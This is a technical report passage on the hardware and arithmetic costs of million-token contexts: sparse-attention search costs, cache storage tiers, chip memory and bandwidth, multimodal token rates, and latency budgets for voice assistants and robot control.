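In prefill, the chip can apply each weight it reads to thousands of input tokens, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The token at position *n* costs:

- weights: 2 × parameters
- attention: 4 × layers × model width × *n*

Processing one token takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight, plus 4 × layers × width × position FLOP for attention. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The 4 counts one multiplication and one addition per number to compare a query with a key, and the same again to add up the values. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so at position one million, attention takes 2.6 trillion FLOP and the weights take 0.14 trillion. The two are equal at about position 53,000. Grouped-query attention doesn't reduce this arithmetic, because each query head still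 makes its own comparisons.

Adding up the cost of every position in a prompt of *N* tokens gives:

total ≈ 2 × parameters × *N* + 2 × layers × model width × *N*²

For a prompt of 128,000 tokens, Singh calculates 39 quadrillion FLOP, 55% of it for attention. One H100 running at 70% of its top speed would need 57 seconds. The same formula gives 35 minutes for a million tokens, so a prompt 7.8 times as long takes 37 times as long to process. (One H100 could not actually hold this model, so these times indicate only the amount of arithmetic.)

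Saving the cache avoids repeating this work for old text, but new tokens still have to attend to the old ones. In Singh's example, the first 96,000 tokens of a 128,000-token prompt are already in the cache. Processing the remaining quarter on a B200 takes 8.8 seconds, over a third of the 25 seconds the whole prompt would take. Once an assistant built on Llama-3-70B had a million tokens of history in its cache, each new token would require about 20 times as much arithmetic as at the start.

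### What sparse attention changes

With sparse attention, each layer attends to a fixed number of entries however long the context gets. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model's arithmetic for one decode step rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to 1 million tokens. For Llama-3-70B, the formulas above give an 18-fold rise over the same range. DeepSeek's figure counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter, to reflect how quickly chips can perform them.

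The chip also reads far less. To search a context of a million tokens, it reads 2.5 search keys of 68 bytes for each token in the context, or 170 MB in total. The entries that the layers then select total only about 6 MB. The chip reads much more data for the weights, even though V4.1-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It uses 16 billion parameters per token in decode, which would take up 8 GB even at 4 bits each. By this estimate, the context for a single user would have to reach about 47 million tokens for the chip to read as much for the search as for the weights.

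Only 8 billion parameters are active in prefill, because most of the prompt skips the last 20 of the 40 layers. DeepSeek calls the first 20 layers the "causal encoder" and the last 20 the "decoder". In an ordinary model, each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so the server has to run every layer to fill the cache. Here, the server can fill the decoder's long-term cache from the encoder's output, which nearly halves the prefill arithmetic. Newly generated tokens still go through all 40 layers, because the last layers produce the prediction.

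The sliding windows complicate this, because each decoder layer computes the keys and values for recent tokens from its own input. Filling the windows exactly would require running the last 2,560 tokens of the prompt (128 tokens × 20 layers) through the decoder. DeepSeek runs only the last 128 and reports a negligible loss of quality. The reduction matters most for agents, which add many short inputs to a long history, because 2,560 extra tokens could outnumber the new ones.

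### The search still grows with length

A layer's indexer finds the most relevant entries for the layer to attend to, normally by scoring every earlier entry for every new token. Each comparison takes little compute, but the number per token grows with the context, so the total over a prompt grows with the square of the prompt's length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash merges tokens in groups of four before searching, and a million-token prompt still needs about 125 billion comparisons between a token and an entry in every layer that searches.

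Park and Hwu timed such a prompt on two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3, which is from the Chinese company Z.ai. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scoring the entries and selecting the best took 53% of prefill time, 2.4 times as long as the attention itself. On GLM-5.3, it took 58% of prefill time, 5.2 times as long as the attention. Both models processed less than half as many tokens per second with a million-token prompt as with a 256,000-token one.

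*LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) also reports that the search takes up to 90% of a layer's time at about a million tokens. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) found that it took 98% of an attention layer's prefill time on GLM-5.3-Flash at 10 million tokens. If the search took no time, that layer would be 58 times as fast in prefill and 8.9 times as fast in decode. Merging tokens before the search, as DeepSeek-V4 does, divides the work by a constant, but the work still grows with context length. *SPIN* (2026) reports that the indexer still accounts for a major part of V4's delay between output tokens at context lengths of 512,000 to 1 million tokens.

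V4.1-Flash reduces the number of full searches. In the decoder, the first layer to run a search scores the whole context and passes on a shortlist, for example the best 2,048 blocks of eight positions. Later decoder layers search only those 16,384 positions. As a result, only four layers scan the whole context, three in the encoder and one in the decoder.

A faster search may miss relevant entries. HiSA, an earlier method, groups consecutive entries into blocks and scores only the average of each block. One relevant entry among many irrelevant ones barely changes the average, so HiSA can discard the block containing that entry. On GLM-5.3, with a fixed number of candidates, HiSA found 84% of the entries that a full search would select at 16,000 tokens, but only 42% at 256,000.

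Park and Hwu group entries by similarity instead of position. At a million tokens, their index found 87% of the right entries, compared with 70% for HiSA at nearly the same speed. They also ran GLM-5.3 on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks, with prompts of up to 512,000 tokens. It scored 81.8% with the full search, 77.5% with their index and 62.6% with HiSA, when both shortcuts had the same candidate limit.

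Kubicek and colleagues arrange the groups in a tree, so that the number of comparisons per token grows only with the logarithm of the context length. But on GLM-5.3-Flash at 10 million tokens, the tree reached 55.8 on RULER, while a version that scores every group reached 66.8. The tree should also make prefill faster only beyond 10 million tokens. At the context lengths that current products offer, scoring every group is both faster and more accurate.

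### Time to first token at a million tokens

The figures below are for a new prompt with no saved cache. All are measurements except the last row, which Vaske and Giannios estimated in *1 million token context* (2025), written for the memory manufacturer Micron. The SubQ Savant row comes from Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026).

| Model and chips | 1 million tokens | Longer prompts | Source |
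|---|---|---|---|
| SubQ Savant | 10.3 s | 45.0 s at 4 million | Subquadratic |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 8 B300 | 13.5 s | 273 s at 10 million | Kubicek and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 8 H200 | 18.1 s | 452 s at 10 million | Kubicek and colleagues |
| Qwen-3.8-27B, 8 B300 | 31.6 s | 2,172 s at 10 million | Kubicek and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with AttentionIndex, 8 B200 | 42 s | – | Park and Hwu |
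| Qwen-3.8-27B, 8 H200 | 65.3 s | 4,582 s at 10 million | Kubicek and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 with AttentionIndex, 8 B200 | 78 s | – | Park and Hwu |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 8 B200 | over 2 minutes | – | Vaske and Giannios |

The rows differ in model size, chips and software, so they can't be used to rank the attention methods. Even for one model on the same chips, the way the server divides the work can greatly affect speed. GLM-5.3-Flash took 18.1 seconds on eight H200 chips when each chip handled part of the text, but 45.1 seconds when the chips divided the weights and each ran the whole search.

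On the H200 chips, Qwen-3.8-27B, which has no sparse attention, took 70 times as long for 10 million tokens as for 1 million. Linear growth would give 10 times and purely quadratic growth 100 times. GLM-5.3-Flash took 25 times as long, so its sparse attention helped a lot, but its time still grew much faster than linearly.

Decoding slowed much less. As the context grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens, the time per output token rose from 9.1 to 32.1 ms for Qwen and from 8.2 to 17.9 ms for GLM. Even at 10 million tokens, both models wrote faster than people read, but the wait before the first token was 76 minutes for Qwen and 7.5 minutes for GLM.

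SubQ Savant, which Subquadratic released on December 2, 2026, comes closest to linear growth in prefill time, taking 4.4 times as long for four times as many tokens. The company says the model's search and attention both scale linearly with prompt length. At 4 million tokens, one of its attention layers needs 1/575 as many FLOP in prefill as standard grouped-query attention. Ten seconds is still a long pause in a conversation, so an assistant with a million tokens of history would need to keep its cache between replies with any of these models.

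## The chips, racks and storage that hold long contexts

A server can keep a saved cache in several kinds of memory. The fastest kinds are small and expensive, and the cheapest can take half a minute to deliver a large cache to the chip. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, contains most of them. It is a rack (a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator) with 72 linked Rubin chips to run the model and 36 general-purpose Vera processors to manage the work.

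### From on-chip memory to flash

The table shows how long one Rubin chip would take to read a million-token cache from each place. The cache is 131 GB for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 GB for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Location of the cache | Capacity | Read speed | Llama-3.1-8B | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM on the same chip | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 7 ms | 0.05 ms |
| HBM elsewhere in the rack | 20.7 TB in all | 1.5 TB/s | 87 ms | 0.6 ms |
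| Host memory, beside a Vera processor | up to 1.5 TB | 0.9 TB/s | 146 ms | 1 ms |
| Another machine on the network | varies | 0.225 TB/s | 0.6 s | 4 ms |
| CXL memory module | 512 GB | 0.064 TB/s | 2 s | 14 ms |
| Flash card | 4.1 TB | 0.004 TB/s | 33 s | 0.2 s |

The first four rows use Nvidia's published specifications. Manufacturers usually quote a link's speed as the total for both directions, so the table gives half the quoted figure. CXL is a standard connection that lets a processor use memory in a separate device. The table uses the CXL module that Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) assume in *Scalable Processing-Near-Memory for 1M-Token LLM Inference*. The flash card comes from a rough comparison by Google researchers Ma and Patterson (2026) in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. All the times are lower bounds because they ignore software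 delays and other traffic on the link.

When a user returns after a break, the server has to restore the cache only once, so even flash is fast enough. By the prefill formula, a Rubin chip running at 70% of its 16-bit speed would need about 100 seconds to process a million tokens from scratch with Llama-3.1-8B, three times as long as reading the saved cache from a single flash card. With V4.1-Flash, the wait would be 0.2 seconds, which the user would hardly notice.

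Decode rereads the cache for every token, so Llama could produce at most 7 tokens per second with its cache in host memory. The cache of an active conversation therefore has to be in HBM. Sparse attention relaxes this requirement. V4.1-Flash reads only about 176 MB per token at this length, which host memory could deliver in 0.2 ms.

A session that lasts for months can move between kinds of memory and storage. HBM holds the weights and the conversations the model is currently answering. Host memory suits a conversation whose user has paused for a few minutes, and flash suits one from last month. For these older conversations, Nvidia sells a storage system called CMX, which Hashrate Index describes as extending the chips' memory into solid-state drives for KV cache data.

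Chips also have built-in memory called SRAM, which is faster than HBM but much smaller. Google's TPU 8i, a chip for running models, has 384 MB of it. If nothing else used that space, it could hold the cache for about 2,900 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B or 430,000 with V4.1-Flash. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the designers chose this size to suit the KV caches of reasoning models.

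Weights are harder to fit in SRAM. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that Nvidia's Groq 3 chip has about 500 MB of SRAM, and Wccftech gives its bandwidth as 150 TB/s, almost eight times that of Rubin's HBM. But a model with 1.6 trillion weights would fill at least 1,600 of these chips, even at 4 bits per weight. Ma and Patterson point out that Groq and Cerebras, another chip company, both began with SRAM-only designs and later had to add external memory. Nvidia now sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside Rubin racks.

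Published prices are incomplete. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* links to an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, has tripled in price to $53 per gigabyte. At that price, the HBM in a Vera Rubin rack costs about $1.1 million, out of $9.1 million for the whole rack. Enough HBM to hold a million tokens costs about $6,900 with Llama-3.1-8B and $47 with V4.1-Flash.

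Ordinary server memory (DRAM) is much cheaper. *Reimagining LLM Inference Infrastructure with Memory-Centric KV Cache Servers* (Kiyawat and Skadron, 2026) assumes a price for specialised modules that implies $3 to $6 per gigabyte for standard ones, though prices have risen sharply this year. Flash costs about a fifth as much per gigabyte as DRAM, according to *KVNAND* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

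### Nvidia's and Google's current chips

Rubin is already shipping in volume. In early December an Nvidia vice-president said the company was delivering more than 1,000 racks a month, according to 박 (2026), *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, on the South Korean site iNews24. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists the TPU 8i as "coming soon".

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | 4-bit arithmetic, in quadrillion FLOP/s | Time to read the whole memory |
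|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | none | 24 ms |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | about 8 TB/s | 10 | 24 ms |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 35 | 15 ms |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 10.1 | 33 ms |
| Google TPU 8i Max | 288 or 576 GB | 17.2 TB/s | 20.2 | 17 or 33 ms |

The H100 row follows from Kiyawat and Skadron's totals for a cluster of 19 chips. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* gives the B200's memory size. The B200's arithmetic speed follows from its ratio to Rubin, which Tom's Hardware reported in January, and its bandwidth follows from a ratio in *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) for a later version of the same chip. Tom's Hardware also gives the TPU 8i figures.

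Rubin is slower than Nvidia first announced. In January the company promised 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth per chip, 15% more than it lists now. The bandwidth of the links between chips has also dropped, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. Schilling reported the reductions in *Für Vera Rubin*, published on the German site Hardwareluxx in October. Comparisons from before then overstate Rubin's advantage. Nvidia also advertises 50 quadrillion FLOP/s for running models, but that figure assumes sparse arithmetic, which lets the chip skip some of the calculations. The table uses the figure for dense arithmetic.

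Google announced the TPU 8i Max on November 9 for models with very long contexts. Dotson (2026) writes in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that it has twice as much HBM as the 8i, but Google Cloud promises twice the HBM *bandwidth*. If only the bandwidth doubles, a chip could read its context faster but could not hold more of it.

The last column of the table gives the longest a decode step can take if the chip reads everything in its memory once. Even the slowest chip could then produce 30 tokens per second, which is faster than people read. So for a conversation at human pace, memory capacity limits context length before bandwidth does. An agent that reasons through thousands of tokens before answering would still benefit from more bandwidth.

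### Growth in arithmetic and memory

Ma and Patterson argue that hardware has been developing in the wrong direction for decode. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, and Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep widening.

Whether the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has widened since depends on the number format. Between the H100, from 2022, and Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic became 4 times as fast and memory bandwidth 5.7 times as fast, so the gap narrowed. But Rubin can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot, and its 4-bit speed is 35 times the H100's 16-bit speed. A 4-bit number takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, so Rubin can read about 23 times as many numbers per second as the H100 can at 16 bits. By this measure, the gap has widened, but only by a factor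 of about 1.5. These figures are per package, and a Rubin package contains two large pieces of silicon.

Memory capacity has grown most slowly, by a factor of 3.6. The H100 has six stacks of memory chips around its edge. Kiyawat and Skadron explain that adding more memory would require either a larger processor than current manufacturing allows, to fit a seventh stack, or taller stacks, which are hard to cool. Rubin has eight stacks. HBM4 has twice as many connections per stack as the previous generation. This accounts for the jump in bandwidth, since each connection is slightly slower than before, according to Ma and Patterson's table.

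Chipmakers can also change the balance between arithmetic and memory by making separate chips for training and for running models. In January, Ma and Patterson noted that no GPU or TPU had been designed solely for running language models. In April, Google announced the TPU 8t for training and the 8i mainly for serving. Google said in its Hot Chips talk, covered in ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), that serving needs more HBM for each unit of arithmetic. The 8i can do about 1,170 FLOP for each byte it reads, compared with 1,930 for the 8t and 1,820 for Rubin. All three ratios are still far higher than decode needs when it reads each user's cache.

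### Why a very large model needs linked chips

At 4.5 bits each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would fill 900 GB, which would require at least four Rubin chips or twelve H100s.

A single Vera processor has enough host memory for the weights, and keeping them there would work for one user, though slowly. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token, or about 28 GB, which the link to a Rubin chip could deliver in 31 ms. But different users' tokens need different weights, so a step that serves hundreds of users needs nearly all of the model's weights. Reading 900 GB over the same link would take a second.

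The server divides the weights among the HBM of many chips. In each layer, a token's list of numbers may have to travel to the chips that hold the weights it needs, and the results have to return. These messages are small but frequent, so Ma and Patterson argue that the delay per message matters more than the bandwidth of the links. To reduce this delay, Google rearranged its network so that a message within a group of TPU 8i chips passes through at most 7 links, compared with 16 in the older layout. One group contains 1,152 chips according to StorageReview, which comes to about 332 TB of HBM.

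The weights take up a fixed amount of space however many chips share them, so larger groups have much more room for users. Suppose that the server sets aside a tenth of the HBM for software and intermediate results. The space for caches is then:

cache space = 0.9 × chips × 288 GB − 900 GB

V4-Pro's cache takes about 4.9 GB per million tokens, which gives:

| Rubin chips | HBM | Left for caches | Conversations of a million tokens |
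|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 TB | 0.14 TB | about 27 |
| 8 | 2.3 TB | 1.2 TB | about 240 |
| 72 | 20.7 TB | 17.8 TB | about 3,600 |

Going from four chips to eight increases the number of conversations they can hold almost ninefold. A rack divided into 18 separate groups of four chips could hold only about 490 conversations, because 18 copies of the weights would take up most of the memory.

The number of conversations that fit depends at least as much on the model's attention design. If V4-Pro needed as much cache per token as Llama 3.1 405B, the full rack would hold 34 conversations instead of 3,600. Compute and link bandwidth are also limits, since 3,600 active users would have to share them. Nvidia reports more than 150 tokens per second per user for V4-Pro on the previous generation of rack.

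### Moving the cache or the arithmetic into cheaper memory

Ma and Patterson's main proposal for capacity is high-bandwidth flash, which would stack flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM chips and read them all in parallel. The flash memory maker SanDisk first suggested the idea, and SK Hynix later joined the work.

| | HBM4 stack | High-bandwidth flash stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 GB | 512 GB |
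| Read bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Power | 40 W | under 80 W |
| Delay before a read | 10–100 nanoseconds | a few microseconds |
| Smallest read | 32 bytes | 4,096 bytes |

Flash also wears out as a system writes to it. Ma and Patterson therefore rule it out for a cache that grows with every token, and recommend it for weights and for context that changes slowly, such as a company's code. An assistant's older history might suit flash too, since the server would write it once and then mostly read it. But sparse attention could waste much of the bandwidth. One of V4.1-Flash's cache entries takes 288 bytes, so fetching a scattered entry would mean reading about 14 times as much data as the entry contains. To avoid this, a server would have to store entries next to each other if the model tends to use them together.

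A second group of proposals puts small processors beside cheap memory, so the cache can stay where it is. In Kim and colleagues' design, the GPU handles the weights, while each CXL module holds part of the cache, selects the relevant blocks and computes the attention itself. The module can read its own memory at 1.1 TB/s, about 17 times the speed of its link, and it sends back only the short result. Compared with a system that fetches the selected blocks to the GPU, the researchers report up to 21.9 times the throughput and as little as one-sixtieth of the energy per token, for models of up to 405 billion weights and contexts of up to a million tokens. These are best-case figures for a proposed design that needs custom circuits.

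Kiyawat and Skadron go further and propose servers that can do all of the decoding in memory. They cite production systems that reuse 50 to 90% of their cached keys and values, so much of the work is finding old results. In what they call a back-of-envelope analysis, DeepSeek-R1 writes 32,000 tokens either on 19 H100s or on 23 memory modules with built-in processors:

| | 19 H100s | Memory-based server |
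|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 1,520 GB | 1,472 GB |
| Total bandwidth | 63.7 TB/s | 150.7 TB/s |
| Tokens per second | 679 | 1,607 |
| Purchase price | $570,000 | $27,664 |
| Power | 18.6 kW | 1.5 kW |

The comparison is too favourable to the memory-based server. The throughput formula assumes that the machine serves one conversation at a time and reads 74 GB of weights for every token, but in practice batching would share each read among many users. The price is also based on an assumption that the special modules cost $12 per gigabyte, two to four times as much as ordinary memory. Even so, the price gap is so wide that the idea could remain viable after a large correction.

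Ma and Patterson are more cautious about putting processors inside the memory chips, because each processor could access only 32 to 64 MB and software would have to split the model into pieces that small. They prefer separate processors placed close to the memory, which give two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt and can each work on 16 to 32 GB. Stacking a processor directly under the memory would save more power but make heat harder to remove.

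For phones and laptops, Deng and colleagues propose KVNAND, a design without DRAM that keeps both weights and cache in flash chips with built-in processors. Computing inside the flash avoids most of the data transfer that would make simply replacing DRAM with flash very slow. They calculate that moving 1,000 tokens of cache out of four flash chips takes 6.9 ms, which would grow to about 7 seconds per output token at a million tokens. In their evaluation, the proposed design was about twice as fast as a similar one that keeps the cache in DRAM, at contexts of up to 10,000 tokens, and it cut memory cost by 69%. It could also run at 100,000 tokens, a tenth of what the leading cloud models accept, while the other design ran out of memory at that length.

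### The 2026 memory shortage

Systems built around memory have become more expensive. Ma and Patterson describe a global shortage of mainstream memory and write that unexpected demand made the prices of all memory and storage devices surge in 2026.

AI demand can affect even phones. Each Rubin rack contains 576 stacks of HBM4, so 1,000 racks a month require 576,000 stacks, as 박 calculates. A rack can also hold up to 54 TB of LPDDR5X, a type of memory common in phones. Deng and colleagues give 8 to 16 GB as typical for a smartphone, so one fully equipped rack uses as much of this memory as roughly 3,400 to 6,800 phones. At 1,000 racks a month, production would use as much as several million phones.

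Memory makers are increasing output. Samsung said with its first-quarter results that it had begun selling both HBM4 and low-power memory modules for Vera Rubin in volume. SK Hynix had led the HBM market until then, so a second large supplier should help increase supply.

More factories may not make HBM cheap, though. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte had already risen 35% between 2023 and 2025, before this year's surge, because taller stacks are harder to manufacture and package. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by about half between 2022 and 2025. They expect the two prices to keep diverging after the shortage ends. The capacity of the underlying DRAM chips is also growing more slowly. It used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest fourfold increase, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten. Flash capacity still doubles every three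 years, so the cost advantage of keeping old context outside HBM will probably grow.

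## What sight, sound and real-time response require

A page of text takes several hundred tokens, while one detailed image can take more than a thousand. A model that continuously processes live video and audio also has to keep up with its input and respond in time.

### From pixels to tokens

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes how the model of the same name turns this grid into tokens it can process together with text.

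The software cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and uses learned weights to turn each patch's 588 colour values into a list of 1,024 numbers. The lists then pass through a vision encoder, a separate 32-layer network that uses attention to update each patch's list with information from the others. The list for a plain blue patch can then reflect whether it belongs to the sky or a car.

Next, the software merges neighbours. It takes each block of 3 × 3 patches and joins their nine lists end to end, which leaves one ninth as many items. A small two-layer network converts each joined list from 9,216 numbers to 5,120, the width of the language model. The result is one visual token, which covers 42 × 42 pixels:

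tokens per image ≈ (width / 42) × (height / 42)

The model scales larger images down to about 1344 × 1344 pixels. An image of that size has 96 × 96 = 9,216 patches, which become 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. At 890 bytes each, they add about 0.9 MB to the global cache.

Scaling an image down is certain to lose detail. A 4K screen has about 4.6 times as many pixels as the cap allows, so letters 12 pixels tall would shrink to less than 6. Merging can keep more detail, because each token has 5,120 numbers to represent an area that started as 5,292 colour values. How much detail the token actually keeps depends on training.

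If the encoder's layers have the usual proportions, it has about 0.4 billion weights and needs roughly 18 trillion FLOP to process a full-size image, more than half of it for attention between patches. The language model needs about 16 trillion more for the 1,024 tokens. One Nvidia Rubin chip running at 70% of its 16-bit speed could do all of this in about 13 ms, though the whole model would not fit on one chip.

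### Tokens per minute and per hour

The number of tokens in a second of video is the number per frame times the frame rate. Doubling the horizontal resolution, vertical resolution and frame rate therefore produces eight times as many tokens.

Most products keep both the frame rate and the number of tokens per frame low. By default, Google samples video for its Gemini models at one frame per second. Google's *Media resolution* lists 70 tokens per frame at the default setting for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, 280 at the high setting, and 25 tokens per second for audio. Google's video guide has slightly different figures (66, 258 and 32), but both sources put video with sound at roughly 100 or 300 tokens per second, depending on the resolution. In a test reported in the GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash*, a 30-minute news broadcast took 191,478 tokens at low resolution (106 per second) and 559,560 at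 high resolution (311 per second). The small excess over Google's figures is probably timestamps and other metadata.

The table uses the *Media resolution* rates for Gemini. The screenshot row uses the research organisation Epoch AI's assumption of 250 tokens per image and two images per second. The last two rows apply DeepSeek's image rate to video, although the model officially accepts only still images and text.

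| Input | Tokens per minute | Tokens per hour | Time to fill a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of speech, 160 words per minute | 200–270 | 12,000–16,000 | 62–83 hours |
| Speech as audio | 1,500 | 90,000 | 11 hours |
| Low-detail video with sound, 1 frame per second | 5,700 | 342,000 | 2.9 hours |
| Detailed video with sound, 1 frame per second | 18,300 | 1.1 million | 55 minutes |
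| Screenshots, 2 per second | 30,000 | 1.8 million | 33 minutes |
| 1344 × 1344 pixels, 1 frame per second | 61,000 | 3.7 million | 16 minutes |
| 1344 × 1344 pixels, 30 frames per second | 1.8 million | 111 million | 33 seconds |

Storing speech as audio takes about six or seven times as many tokens as storing a transcript, but a transcript loses tone of voice, hesitation and background noise. Detailed video takes about 80 times as many tokens as a transcript. At Gemini's token rate, an hour of this video would add about 1 GB to the cache in V4.1-Flash and 144 GB in Llama-3.1-8B.

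Processing thirty full-size images per second, enough for smooth video, would take about 40% of one Rubin chip, by the estimate above. Searching earlier frames takes more computation as the video gets longer, because V4.1-Flash compares each new token with every stored search key, using 32 queries of 128 numbers. After an hour of such video, the three encoder layers that search would need about 42 quadrillion FLOP/s, which exceeds the chip's entire 4-bit speed. At one frame per second, the same search would need only about a thousandth as much, because there would be a thirtieth as many new tokens and a thirtieth as many old ones.

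Another way to save tokens is to load only part of the video. Google documented an agentic mode for this on September 1, 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026). The mode lets a model read a recording's transcript, choose the moments that seem relevant, and load those at whatever frame rate and resolution the question requires. In Google's example, a one-hour lecture takes about 1.08 million tokens with fixed sampling and might take 108,000 in agentic mode. A live assistant could work similarly if its application saved the full recording to disk and the model kept only a rough version in its context, but the model would still need to detect in time that something was worth a closer look.

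### What human senses take in and what behaviour requires

These rates can look excessive or tiny compared with human rates, depending on where in the nervous system the human rate is measured. Zheng and Meister (2024) collected estimates for several stages in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*.

The six million cone cells of one eye, which detect colour, can each transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this before sending it along the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Under strong stimulation, each fibre fires around 50 times per second and carries about 2 bits per signal, so the nerve's capacity is 100 million bits per second or less.

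Behaviour carries far less information. A skilled typist writes 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces 10 bits per second. The estimates for other activities are of a similar size:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
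| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The calculation counts only differences that matter to the task, such as which key the typist presses, and ignores others, such as how hard. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, describes the rate as how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second. A faster connection to the brain would not necessarily raise that rate. The paper repeats Zheng and Meister's half-joking suggestion that typing through an implant with very many channels might be about as fast as a phone call.

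An assistant needs more than 10 bits per second of input because it can't know in advance which details will matter. The 10 bits are what remains after the brain has discarded nearly everything else. Zheng and Meister estimate that the rate of sensory input is about 100 million times that of behaviour, and they call this ratio largely unexplained.

For input, the optic nerve is a fairer comparison. An uncompressed image of 1344 × 1344 pixels holds 43 million bits, so at one image per second, the raw input to V4.1-Flash is within about a factor of two of the nerve's upper limit. At 30 images per second, it would be 1.3 billion bits per second, close to the figure for the cones. Cameras can already supply raw data at roughly the rate of a human eye, though much of it is redundant because neighbouring pixels and successive frames are similar. Models receive so little mainly because developers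 sample the data sparsely.

People also sample sparsely, but they choose where to look. Human vision is sharp only within a few degrees of the centre of gaze, and the impression of a detailed scene comes largely from being able to look anywhere at will. In agentic video, a model similarly selects which parts of a recording to examine, whereas sampling at a fixed rate uses as many tokens on an empty corridor as on a crowded street.

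Assuming about four characters per token and 1 bit per character, Claude Fable 5.2's output of 103 tokens per second is around 400 bits per second, as much as 40 typists produce.

### The time budget in conversation

People leave little time between turns when they talk. In a 2009 study of ten languages, answers to yes-or-no questions began about 200 ms after the question ended, on average. Planning even a single word takes longer than that, so people must start preparing their reply before the other person finishes.

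Many voice assistants chain together a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. Such a system has to decide when the user has stopped talking, often by waiting for a silence. A wait of half a second is already more than twice the usual gap between speakers in human conversation. The system then still has to recognise the speech, generate the first words of the answer and synthesise the first piece of sound.

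Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, avoids the wait by listening and speaking at the same time. It is older than the current commercial products, but Kyutai published enough detail to account for nearly all of its delay:

| Source of delay | Time |
|---|---|
| Collecting one slice of sound | 80 ms |
| Producing the fine detail of the voice one slice after the words | 80 ms |
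| Computation and other overhead | about 40 ms |
| Total | about 200 ms |

Moshi works in steps of 80 ms. At each step it takes in a slice of the user's speech and produces a slice of its own, which may be silence. It doesn't need to mark the end of a turn, and the user can interrupt at any time. By design, Moshi adds a second 80 ms of delay so that it can determine the content of each slice before its exact sound, which improves quality.

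A faster chip could shorten only the last 40 ms. Removing the other 160 ms would require shorter slices or a different way of producing sound. Shorter slices mean more steps per second, so a faster chip would help indirectly.

Large models can also keep up with speech if they don't reason first. Google counts generated speech at 25 tokens per second, which allows 40 ms per token. GLM-5.3-Flash takes only 8.2 ms per token, even with a million tokens of context. Ten seconds of a user's speech is only about 250 tokens, most of which a server can process while the user is still talking. It is harder to give a good answer in time. In 200 ms, GLM-5.3-Flash could produce about 24 tokens of reasoning before it had to start talking, while the strongest models reason for much longer on difficult questions. A system can hide some of the delay by saying something brief, such as "let me think", while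 a slower model works, but the answer still takes just as long to arrive.

### The time budget in robot control

A robot has to respond to objects while they are moving. A glass that falls from a table 75 cm high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a model that samples one frame per second might miss the fall entirely. On average, half the interval between frames passes before a camera even records an event.

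π0, a robot-control model that the American company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, takes images from up to three cameras along with the robot's joint positions and an instruction in words. It has 3.3 billion weights and shrinks each image to 224 × 224 pixels, a thirty-sixth as many as V4.1-Flash accepts. The company measured its delay with three cameras on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers:

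| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 14 ms |
| Processing the images, instruction and joint positions | 32 ms |
| Computing the movements, in ten rounds of refinement | 27 ms |
| Total on the robot's own computer | 73 ms |
| Network delay if the model runs elsewhere | 13 ms |

Some of the robots take 50 commands per second, or one every 20 ms, and the model is too slow to compute each command from a new image. Instead, it plans 50 commands at once, one second's worth. The robot carries out the first 25, and then the model generates a new plan. The robot moves smoothly, but if something slips just after the cameras capture an image, more than half a second can pass before the robot reacts.

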